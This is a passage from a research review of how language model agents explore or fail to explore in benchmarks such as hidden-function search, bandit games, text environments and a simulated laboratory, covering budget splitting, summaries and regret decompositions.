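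Individual runs of Qwen2.5-7B show this more directly. In the tree, it followed almost every branch it entered as far as it could, whatever the values. In a typical failed run on the hidden function, it spread its first six queries over the interval and made the other 42 near local peaks. On MaxSatSearch, it often changed a single variable between attempts, which rarely satisfies a condition that needs four correct values at once. In some runs, it found a fairly good answer and then submitted it repeatedly until the budget ran out.

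More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini did worse at medium effort than at minimal effort on the first two tasks and about the same on the third, while GPT-5 nano improved on the hidden function task but not on the others. Models could still do some reasoning in the settings without built-in reasoning, because the required answer format included a field for the model's reason.

The researchers varied the programs' settings to check whether the programs did better only because they had been tuned to the tasks' traps. On the hidden function, for instance, the program beat every model as long as it used at least half its budget on the broad search. GPT-5 also stayed behind the program on all six additional versions of the tasks, although by only 0.07 to 0.11 on the three MaxSatSearch ones. On 50 random versions of each task, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42, while the programs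 averaged 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also report that the models gain little from a larger budget. This is clear for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score in the tree stayed at 0.71 or 0.72 as the budget rose from 36 to 60 queries. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 over the same range, so it did benefit from some of the extra queries.

### Why separate runs can beat one long run

JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the same budget among two, three or four separate runs, which did not share results, and kept the best value from any of them. In principle this can't beat a single run by an ideal agent, because the agent could make the same queries in one run of 48 as in four runs of 12. This also holds in the tree, where all the runs start from the root and their combined nodes therefore stay connected. A single run even has an advantage, since the agent can use early results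 to choose later queries.

Splitting nevertheless helped in most cases. With four runs, GPT-5's score in the tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94, and GPT-5 nano's score at medium effort rose from 0.48 to 0.96 on the hidden function. Some scores fell, although the paper describes the improvement as universal. Qwen3-4B dropped from 0.91 to 0.85 in the tree with two runs, and GPT-5 dropped from 0.78 to 0.76 on MaxSatSearch with four.

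The models did not have to explore any better within a run to achieve this gain, because each restart took them back to the root of the tree and gave them another chance to pick a good gateway. Twelve queries are exactly enough to follow a good branch to its end. An agent that picks a gateway at random in each run and follows it blindly has a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.94 of entering a good branch in at least one of four runs, for an average score of about 0.95. Eight of the ten model settings scored between 0.91 and 0.96.

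Run length also matters. With 36 queries in total, GPT-5 scored 0.93 in three runs of twelve queries each but only 0.65 in four runs of nine, which are too short to reach the end of a good branch.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also give a general condition. Let q(x) be the probability that a single run succeeds with a budget x, where x = 1 is the full budget and success means reaching some chosen score. Splitting the budget into p equal runs raises the chance of success if

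$$1 - \left(1 - q(x/p)\right)^p > q(x)$$

The left side is the probability that at least one of the p short runs succeeds. Suppose q(x) = 0.2√x. One run with the full budget succeeds with probability 0.20. If the budget is split equally across four runs, each succeeds with probability 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1. All four fail with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.34. Splitting helps here because cutting the budget to a quarter only halves a run's chance of success.

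The paper's theorem covers all curves of the form q(x) = cx^α, with α between 0 and 1. Writing y for the success probability of one short run turns the condition into

$$1 - (1 - y)^p > p^{\alpha} y$$

When y is close to 0, the left side is about py, which is larger than p^α y because α is less than 1. As y grows, the left side flattens out while the right side rises linearly, so the two cross exactly once. Splitting the budget helps below the crossing point and hurts above it. For four runs and a square-root curve, the two sides cross where a single long run would succeed about 91% of the time.

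The theorem gives the conditions under which splitting the budget helps, but it does not explain why a model's chance of success grows so slowly with its budget. Early commitment is a plausible reason. If an agent settles on a region within its first ten queries, the remaining queries add little, and starting over helps more than continuing.

### Summaries that point out the gaps

A second remedy keeps a single run but replaces its history with a summary at regular intervals. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B. A program wrote the summary as a handover note, as if a previous agent had been terminated and the model was its replacement. For the hidden function, the note listed all past queries in order of x and the unexplored gaps between them, and included a question about whether the previous agent had got stuck on a local peak.

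With 48 queries, the best results came from four or six summaries per run. Scores rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on the hidden function, from 0.71 to 0.82 in the tree and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. On the 50 random versions of each task, four summaries raised the averages to 0.36, 0.81 and 0.57, still well below the programs' scores.

The model could have worked out every fact in the summaries from its history, but the summaries also contained advice. The note for the tree included advice not to "blindly continue the last path" and to consider switching. The gain could come from the shorter history, the list of gaps, the advice, or the suggestion that someone else had made the earlier choices, and the experiment does not separate these causes. The successful GPT-4 prompt of 2024 has a similar problem because it combined a summary with a hint and a request to reason.

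### Environments with hidden rules

In the three search tasks, the agent knows how the environment works and only has to find the best point in it. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, tested agents that must also discover the rules. Their benchmark has four environments with 30 tasks each and allows up to 200 steps in the first and 120 in the others:

- A row of lights, each of which responds to its switch only if certain other lights are on or off. The agent has to turn them all on.
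- A simulated stock market, in which a few hidden factors drive the prices.
- A power grid, in which the output of wind and solar plants varies in hidden cycles.
- A software project that runs only with a compatible set of package versions.

The results below are success rates, or profits for the stock market, averaged over four attempts per task. GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the prompt included the hidden rules.

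| Environment | Humans | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro, given the rules | GPT-5, given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 81.7% | 44.2% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Stock market | +92.6% | +67.7% | +17.3% | +135.5% | +132.0% |
| Power grid | 25.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Software project | 77.5% | 65.8% | 62.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

In three of the four environments, both models did far better once they had the rules, so their main difficulty was finding the rules rather than acting on them. The exception was the power grid, where the rules did not help at all. Gemini 3 Pro's average there was also higher than the human average, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that models remain far below humans. However, humans solved more of the power-grid tasks at least once in four attempts, 60% against 36.7%.

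Xu and colleagues read 47 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed runs and classified what had gone wrong. They found exploration limitations in 38, meaning that the agent settled on a mediocre strategy without systematically testing its assumptions. They also found memory problems in 27, repetition of actions that had already failed in 13, and poor planning in only two.

In a typical case from the lights task, suppose that light 3 responds only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent turns on light 2, tries light 3 and succeeds. Because light 1 happened to be off, the agent concludes that light 3 needs only light 2. Later, with light 1 on, the switch for light 3 stops working and the agent cannot explain why. Testing light 3 again with light 1 on would have revealed the second condition, but the agent had no obvious reason to doubt a rule that had just worked.

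Better exploration would not necessarily have saved all 38 of the 47 runs that had exploration problems, because the totals imply that at least 18 of them also had memory problems. The set-up also made memory harder than it needed to be. At every step, the model saw its past actions and their results but not its earlier reasoning, so it had to reconstruct which explanations it had been considering. In the software environment, Gemini 3 Pro also did worse with more history, succeeding in 76.7% of attempts when it saw the last 100 turns and 65.8% when it saw up to 200.

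For most models, the share of solved tasks rose at first and then levelled off, so more steps alone did not solve the problem. Models that spent more of their steps on immediate, unproductive repetition solved fewer tasks. More reasoning before each step did help. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 7.5% of the light puzzles at low reasoning effort, 16.7% at medium and 27.5% at high.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs, so trying everything at random does badly. Human testers solved all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at release. That figure does not cover models released since then. The score also reflects several abilities at once,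 so an agent can explore thoroughly and still do badly because it fails to infer the goal or plan a way to reach it.

### Finishing a task without learning the environment

An agent can also complete its task while learning little about its surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured task completion and knowledge of the environment separately, using a method called Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text games with rooms, containers, keys and locked doors, and gave agents 224 tasks that together covered as much of each game as possible. The agents then answered 1,967 questions about where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and hidden properties such as whether a box was locked.

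GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks but answered only 50.2% of the questions correctly. It did best on questions about the locations of objects, at 62.5%, and worst on questions about hidden properties, at 35.9%. An agent can often learn an object's location by entering the room, but it finds out that a box is locked only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is a lack of active exploration.

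The quiz scores do not support that conclusion well. If an agent had never seen the evidence for an answer, the scoring program changed the correct answer to "not answerable" so that the agent would not lose points for places it had not visited. A wrong answer about a locked box therefore means that the agent forgot or misread what it had seen, or guessed when it should have answered "not answerable". An agent that explores very little can still get a high score by recognizing which questions it can't answer.

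This may be why Qwen3-32B scored 58.6% on the quiz, higher than GPT-5.1, even though it completed only 34.4% of the tasks with its full history in the prompt. The share of facts that each agent had the chance to observe would be a better measure of exploration. A low share would not necessarily be a failure, since an agent asked to fetch an apple has no reason to test every lock on the way.

### Detecting exploration errors from actions

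We can call something an exploration error only if we know that the agent should have been exploring at that moment. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed an environment where it is always clear whether the agent should be exploring. (This is not the Park whose group tested importance weighting.) The agent moves one cell at a time over a grid map and discovers what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells contain subtasks with meaningless names such as "QAK6", and the agent can complete a subtask only after completing its prerequisites. The agent succeeds if it completes the final subtask within a fixed number of steps.

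A subtask is pending when the agent knows where it is and has met its prerequisites. At each step, the state of the map determines what the agent should do:

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| No subtask is pending | Explore |
| The final subtask is pending | Exploit, by going to it |
| Other subtasks are pending and no reachable cells remain unexplored | Exploit |
| Other subtasks are pending and unexplored cells remain | Either |

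A step counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. That test alone misses an agent that wanders back and forth between two unexplored areas, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a second score, which starts again from zero whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a subtask:

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

The term c_t counts the closed loops in the agent's path since its last progress. The other two terms count how often the agent has used the same connection between cells (e_t) or visited the same cell (n_t) beyond the second time. The method allows two uses because even an efficient explorer may have to go into a dead end and come back out. When there are several useful destinations, a step that increases S_t is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. An agent that walks back and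 forth along the same corridor makes an error on its third crossing at the latest.

The error counts towards exploration or exploitation depending on the situation, or towards both if either would have been reasonable. The method doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning or assume a particular best route. But it catches only steps that no sensible strategy would include, so an agent that explores slowly but systematically makes no errors by this measure.

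Park and colleagues tested 13 models at temperature 0. Exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates between models, while exploitation error accounted for 0.6%. This follows partly from the design, because an agent can't complete a subtask that it never finds. But the design didn't guarantee such a large difference, and the result shows that failing models mostly failed while looking for subtasks.

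Many of these errors were failures of record-keeping. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 an up-to-date list of explored cells, unexplored cells and known subtasks, its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and its success rate rose from 63% to 93%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 52% to 89%. Both models could choose sensible destinations once they no longer had to remember where they had been. A one-sentence instruction to prioritize exploration also raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, and one to prioritize exploitation lowered it to 50%.

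Giving the subtasks recognizable names had mixed effects. In a small cooking version of the task, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% with these names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, and it made more exploration errors.

### Results for the strongest models

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached a success rate of 100% in the grid environment, so not all language model agents explore poorly. In the second half of a run, Gemini 3.1 Pro still entered unexplored cells on its way to known destinations, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to walk through cells it already knew, even when a route through new ones was equally short. This did no harm on these maps, but Claude Opus 4.6 missed information it could have gathered without extra steps. Claude Opus 4.5 has also shown high coverage in text environments, as a later section describes.

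The clearest evidence of early commitment comes from weaker models or limited reasoning effort. JafariRaviz and colleagues never ran GPT-5 above minimal effort, and they didn't test budget splitting or summaries on any model released in 2026. GPT-5 mini's poor results at medium effort show that some reasoning is not enough for a small model, but we can't infer from them how a large model would perform with more reasoning. Xu and colleagues come closest to testing a leading model of its time, with Gemini 3 Pro. They ran GPT-5 at medium effort, and the gains of gpt-oss-120b suggest that higher effort might have improved GPT-5's results.

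Newer models still differ widely in how thoroughly they search. *MNIST-PRO* (August 2026) has agents uncover a hidden handwritten digit by moving over it piece by piece. Claude Fable 5 uncovered between 77% and 82% of the strokes, the highest share of any model tested, and rarely returned to places it had already seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after an average of 3.5 moves and covered only 57.7% of the image when it had the full history of its views. With a map of the explored area instead, it made 6.2 moves and covered 71.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had such a map on the harder level, made 61.4 moves on average, but 46.1% of them led back to places it had already visited.

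## Errors that resemble too little exploration

An agent that ends up with a poor option may have explored too little, but other errors can have the same result. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button eight times for an average reward of 0.2, a blue one twice for an average of 0.5, and a green one once for a reward of 0.9. It has never pressed the yellow one. At least five errors are now possible:

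- Greedy choice: the agent presses green because green has the best average so far, and never tries yellow.
- Frequency bias: it presses red because red appears most often in its history.
- A gap between knowing and doing: it works out that it should try yellow next, then presses green.
- Running out of ideas: nobody has given it a list of the buttons, and it doesn't come up with yellow.
- Trusting a lucky result: when it has to name the best button, it names green on the strength of one press.

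These errors need different remedies. Telling an agent to explore may help if it is greedy, but it does little if the agent works out what to try and then does something else, or if it has nothing new to try.

### Low coverage and frequency bias

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters for greedy choice, frequency bias and a gap between knowing and doing. Their main task had ten buttons named after colours and lasted 50 rounds. Over 64 games, they measured coverage, the share of buttons the model pressed at least once. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the 2B model covered 40% of the buttons, and the 9B and 27B models covered 65%. Coverage stopped rising after about ten of the 50 rounds. With 20 buttons, the larger models covered only 45%.

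At 65% coverage, the best button may be untried in up to a third of games, and the model can't find it by comparing the others more carefully. But coverage also depends on how the task is worded. With numbers instead of colours as labels, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the options when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. Numbers may make it easier to notice which options are missing from the history.

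A model that copies its own past choices would leave most buttons untried, as a greedy model does, so low coverage alone does not prove that a model is greedy. To test for copying, Schmied and colleagues generated short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave each button. They counted choosing the repeated button as frequency bias only if the prompt showed a better one.

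The 2B model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, and its certainty tended to rise with each repetition. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily. In a real game, frequency bias would reinforce itself, because every press adds another mention of that button to the history. The result would look like early commitment and could be counted as a suffix failure, even though the rewards had little influence on the choices.

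The first version of the paper, from April 2025, suggests that frequency bias is a by-product of pretraining, because models trained by behaviour cloning show a similar "copycat" bias. The version published in 2026 adds insufficient capability as another possible explanation. The comparison between model sizes supports this explanation, since the 27B model was also pretrained but mostly lacks the bias. The 2026 version also reports that the biases persist in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 model families.

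### When a correct calculation does not lead to the right action

To measure the gap between knowing and doing, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's index and act on the result. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest index to the right button, even if some numbers were slightly off. The table shows the results as shares of all steps.

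| | Pressed the button with the highest index | Pressed the best of the buttons already tried | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

According to the paper's text, 87% of calculations were correct, and 58% of those led to a greedy choice and 21% to the optimal one. In the figure, however, the cells for correct calculations add up to about 90% and all six cells add up to 100%, so the 58% must be a share of all steps. As a share of correct calculations it is 64%, the number given in the paper's introduction.

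The study counted a press as greedy if the button had the highest index among those already tried, but as optimal if it had the highest index overall. A press could therefore count as greedy only if an untried button should have come first. UCB tries every option once before comparing them, which amounts to giving untried options an infinite index. So in more than half of all steps, the model pressed a button it had already tried when it should have pressed a new one under UCB. This calculation and the low coverage are evidence of the same failure. "Knowing" here means only that the written numbers identified the right button, which does not show that the model had concluded it should press an untried one.

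The balance between the two kinds of error varies between models. *PaperGuide* (2026) applied a similar test with three options to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, and when it was correct, the model acted on it 41.6% of the time. A random guess among three options would be right more often, so many answers probably contained no usable calculation. This fits the delegation test described earlier, in which the same Qwen model stopped favouring the worse peer once a program did the calculation for it.

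A similar gap appears in tasks that require no exploration. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze, so the agent had nothing to discover. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to detect the agent's position and whether it had the key. They also inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each situation.

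They could then calculate how much value a move lost compared with the best move, given what the probes had detected. This loss, which they call the belief-action gap, averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimate is rough because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing randomly among the four directions would predict 25%. Simpler evidence comes from three example failures, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved towards the wall.

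### What training and forced trials changed

Schmied and colleagues also tested several remedies, which help locate the problem. The simplest was to make the agent try every option once at the start of the game. This reduced regret more than any other remedy that didn't give the model a teacher to copy, and the 27B model came close to UCB. The model could evidently choose well once it had a result for each option, but on its own it had ignored some options and so had no results for them.

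Training on reward had a smaller effect. The 2B and 9B models played bandit games, writing their own reasoning before each choice, and were trained on the game's reward, with a penalty for answers that contained no valid choice. Regret fell for both models. The 2B model's coverage of ten options fell at first but was 12 percentage points above its starting level after 30,000 updates. The share of choices that showed frequency bias dropped from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions of a button, but it remained high with many repetitions.

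Giving the 2B model a bonus of 1 the first time it tried each option in a game raised its coverage to 70%, from about 50% with ordinary training on reward, and lowered its regret further. The game's reward alone had apparently been too weak a signal. An agent that tries a new button usually gives up some reward at once and recovers it only if the button turns out well and enough rounds remain, whereas the bonus rewards the trial immediately. The bonus would work poorly in a task with thousands of options, because it is the same for every new option, however unpromising.

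Training on reward can reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Qwen3-4B had to explore three text environments without being given a task. Training it to complete tasks beforehand reduced its average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%.

Reasoning mattered during training too. The 2B model trained without reasoning only just matched the untrained model with reasoning. Raising the limit on answer length from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. Training also raised the 2B model's average score against a random opponent in noughts and crosses from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. When the prompt did not list the legal moves, the average was only 0.45.

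The most effective training was imitation of UCB, an algorithm that explores well. Schmied and colleagues ran UCB on 32,000 games and trained the 2B model to reproduce its 1.6 million choices. The trained model had about as little regret as UCB, whether or not the examples included the written calculations. A 2B model is therefore large enough to explore well in this task, so something other than size must have caused its poor exploration before training.

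A model can achieve low regret without copying the exploration of the algorithm it was trained to imitate. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that models trained to imitate UCB can outperform it by exploiting more than UCB does. They recommend looking beyond average regret. Schmied and colleagues' results with 20 options illustrate the problem, since even the untrained 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds. They attribute this to the short games. UCB spent 20 of its 50 rounds trying every option once and had little time left to benefit.

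### A laboratory with noisy measurements

Forcing an agent to try every option works with ten buttons, but not with the 160,000 candidates in Wellocate. Karim and Keon built this simulated laboratory to study how agents divide their measurements between new candidates and repeats. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20. The agent gets 60 measurements, four in each of 15 rounds, and then names one candidate. Its score is that candidate's true value.

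Three features make the task resemble laboratory work:

- Every measurement contains random error, with a standard deviation of about 7.3% of the true value.
- About 15% of measurements fail and return nothing.
- Only the best 7% of candidates can be measured at all. The program rejects any other and asks for a replacement, and after three rejected replacements the agent loses that measurement.

The agent starts with one candidate whose true value it knows. The main version uses an artificial set of values, called the grid, in which the starting candidate has a value of 6.87 and the best candidate 8.76. Two other versions use published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that a model cannot answer from memory.

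Karim and Keon split the agent's shortfall into two parts. Let V* be the true value of the best candidate, V_found the true value of the best candidate that the agent measured, and V_pick the true value of the one it named:

$$V^{*} - V_{\text{pick}} = \underbrace{(V^{*} - V_{\text{found}})}_{\text{exploration loss}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{found}} - V_{\text{pick}})}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

Exploration loss is high if the agent never measured a good candidate, while selection loss is high if it measured one but then named a worse one. Repeating a measurement can reduce selection loss, because the average of several readings is more reliable than a single reading, but it uses up a measurement that could have gone to a new candidate.

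The table shows the results on the grid. Karim and Keon switched reasoning off for Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and kept it to the minimum for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol. All five ran at temperature 0. The last row shows the results of a simple program. Each round, it remeasures its best candidate once and uses the other three measurements on untried candidates that differ from the best one by one letter.

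| Agent | Share of repeats | Exploration loss | Selection loss | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Simple program | 23.8% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

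Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost equally good final choices, so their scores alone do not reveal that they had different problems. The two losses show that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which spent 94% of its measurements on repeats, hardly searched but chose almost perfectly among the few candidates it knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which spent 14% on repeats, searched about as well as the program but often named the wrong candidate.

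The program's lead over the models is smaller than it looks. Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best, an advantage the models did not have. Without any deliberate repeats, the same program reaches only 7.71, about the same as the models.

The same share of repeat measurements can be too high for one task and too low for another. On the grid, the ten best candidates are so close in value that a single reading can easily put them in the wrong order. On GB1 and PhoQ, they are much further apart relative to the noise, and the best simple program repeats at most 1% of its measurements. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated 11% on GB1, not much less than on the grid, but its exploration loss (3.76) was much larger than its selection loss (0.10), the reverse of the grid.

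### Running out of candidates

Three models spent at least three quarters of their measurements on repeats. Karim and Keon tested three explanations for this, giving the models an aid for each one that should help if it was right. A summary with the number of readings and the average for each candidate should help if the models were losing track of their results. A note on how the values depend on the letters should help if they didn't know where to look, and a list of untried candidates should help if they were running out of candidates to try.

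The summary and the note changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, and raised it in half of the cases. The list reduced the share by 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. In the 2024 bandit experiments, by contrast, a summary was part of the only prompt that worked for GPT-4. The options in those experiments were already in the prompt, whereas an agent in Wellocate has to invent each new candidate, and the program rejected roughly 70% of the new candidates the three models proposed.

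The list made the greatest difference on GB1. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of only 3.9 different candidates per campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. The list raised the true value of their final choices by more than 3 points from about 1, closing most of the gap to the simple program's 6.09. On the grid, the list helped both models find better candidates, but their selection loss rose by about as much, so their final choices hardly changed.

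These results show that a lack of candidates was part of the problem, but not necessarily the whole problem. The list contained ten candidates close to the agent's best three, ranked by a simple statistical model fitted to the agent's own readings. Some of the improvement on GB1 must be due to that ranking. Even with the list, well over half of the three models' measurements on the grid were still repeats.

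A separate test suggests a more basic habit of repeating measurements. Karim and Keon showed the same three models a history of seven rounds and asked for the next four measurements. The best candidate already had two readings, the program accepted every possible candidate, and the prompt stated that the readings were exact, so a repeat could reveal nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 still used 24% of its measurements on repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3.1 56%. When the prompt stated that the readings were noisy, the shares rose to 62%, 95% and 94%, so the models did take noise into account, but it was not their only reason to repeat. They may have copied candidates from the history, as in the frequency-bias test, or they may have had trouble inventing new ones, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

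More reasoning reduced the repeats but did not improve the results. At medium reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cut their share of repeats on the grid by 7 to 12 percentage points and measured about 4 to 7 more candidates per campaign. Their final choices still became worse, by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because the best candidate they measured was worse than before, which suggests that they chose the additional candidates poorly.

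### Trusting a single reading

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error on the grid. In 78% of its campaigns, its final answer was a candidate it had measured only once, compared with 2% for the simple program.

Relying on one reading per candidate is riskier when an agent tries more candidates, because one of them is more likely to get a high reading by luck. Suppose an agent measures 30 candidates once each, and all have a true value of 7.5. At that value, the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 0.55. The highest of the 30 readings will then average 8.6, which is about two standard deviations above the true value and close to the best true value on the grid.

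Karim and Keon tested how much a final check would have helped by reconstructing Gemini 3.1 Pro's campaigns from their logs and replacing the last round with repeat readings of the three candidates with the highest averages. A fixed rule that discounts averages based on few readings then chose the winner. This recovered 23% of the selection loss. The same rule gained almost nothing when it used the original readings, so the model had too little data to tell the candidates apart, rather than simply misreading it.

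Replacing the last two rounds raised the recovered share to only 27%. By that stage, the model had dozens of candidates with one reading each, too many to check with eight measurements. Karim and Keon suggest that agents repeat promising measurements throughout a campaign, although they did not test this advice on a language model.

However, an agent can make few repeats and still choose well. Karim and Keon also trained a small neural network on reward in randomly generated versions of the grid. In the same campaigns, it made better final choices than all five language models, by 0.10 to 0.25 on average, with only about 10% repeats. Most of those were retries of failed measurements. On GB1, which it had not seen in training, it did much worse than GPT-6.1 Sol.

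### Scoring exploration by what the agent has found

Exploration loss in Wellocate depends on the best single candidate that the agent measured. In other tasks, the agent needs a sequence of actions to earn a reward, and a discovery is worth only as much as the best plan that uses it. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for such tasks. After each attempt, a program calculates the highest return that anyone could achieve using everything the agent has seen so far.

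Let R* be the highest possible return, R_known the highest return achievable with what the agent has seen, and R the return it actually earned. Regret then splits into two gaps:

$$R^{*} - R = \underbrace{(R^{*} - R_{\text{known}})}_{\text{exploration gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{known}} - R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}$$

Suppose the highest possible return is 15, and an agent follows the best route it knows and earns 9. Its regret is 6, all of it due to missing information. On the next attempt it tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, but sees enough to make a return of 12 possible. Its regret has doubled to 12, but the exploration gap, the part due to missing information, has shrunk from 6 to 3. The agent gave up the other 9 points in order to learn.

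Grams and colleagues used this measure in grids of rooms and in mazes with hidden balls worth 1 to 10 points each. An agent could collect up to three balls per attempt within a limited number of moves. The layout stayed the same across attempts, the agent kept its full history, and its instructions were to explore and gather information about the balls. The table shows results for some of the models after their last attempt in the grids of rooms, with the gaps as shares of the highest possible return.

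| Agent | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

The agents' task was to gather information. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini found almost everything it needed for the best possible return, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept collecting balls it already knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless had lower regret. A large exploitation gap is not a fault in this experiment, since the instructions did not ask the agents to maximize their return.

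Random moves left an exploration gap of 0.32, about the same as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Of the eleven models tested, all from 2023 or 2024, only o1-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did clearly better than random moves. All eleven did worse in the mazes, where an early turn determines which areas the agent can still reach.

The instructions also affected the gaps. Mistral Large 2's exploitation gap stayed small when the prompt told it to exploit. When the prompt told it to explore but didn't mention the balls, it gave up more reward, but its exploration gap stayed about the same. Some models with 9 billion parameters or fewer still had large exploration gaps when the prompt asked them only to look for anything new.

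The measure requires an environment where actions have predictable results and a program can find the best plan. Grams and colleagues tried replacing the program with a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, but its results were unreliable. If the model misses a good plan, the measure wrongly attributes the shortfall to the agent's exploration.

### Telling the errors apart

No single measurement identifies all five errors. The most useful tests change one thing, such as the history or the list of options, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

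| Error | Evidence for it | Measurement that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | The agent leaves options untried and prefers the best of those it has tried, even when another appears more often in the history | Reward or regret in a short game |
| Frequency bias | The agent becomes more likely to choose a poor option when the history repeats it | Coverage, which is also low for a greedy agent |
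| Gap between knowing and doing | The written calculation points to one option and the agent chooses another | Any measure based on actions alone |
| Running out of ideas | Exploration loss is high and falls when the agent receives a list of untried options | The share of repeats, which can be high for other reasons |
| Trusting a lucky result | Selection loss is high and the final choice rests on one or two readings | Coverage, which can be high at the same time |

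An agent may have high selection loss because it has too few readings or because it misjudges the ones it has. Researchers can distinguish these causes by applying a fixed selection rule to the agent's own readings, as in the replays of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the rule chooses much better than the agent did, the agent misjudged its data. The experiment with red and green buttons similarly separates sampling loss from inference loss.

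Measures based on actions show that something went wrong but often don't identify the cause. For example, greedy choice, frequency bias and failure to act on a correct calculation can all lead to a suffix failure. The wasted steps that Park and colleagues counted in their grid maps could also have come from bad plans or poor memory, but the test with an up-to-date list of cells pointed to memory.

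## The argument that imitating human text produces poor exploration

One explanation for early commitment is that language models learned from people who already knew what to do, or who wrote as if they did. The argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining makes a model reproduce what writers record.
2. Writers often know the answer before they begin, or leave out the attempts that failed.
3. Copying a better-informed demonstrator does not teach an imitator to look for information.
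4. Later training does not remove the defect.

Researchers have mostly defended these premises separately and in different settings, from simulated navigation to mathematical reasoning. The premise about better-informed demonstrators has a clear theory behind it, while the premise about later training is the most disputed.

### What pretraining copies

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gives to the next token of human text. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation learning as the dominant framework for understanding how language models learn. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, because it learns from situations paired with what a person did in them.

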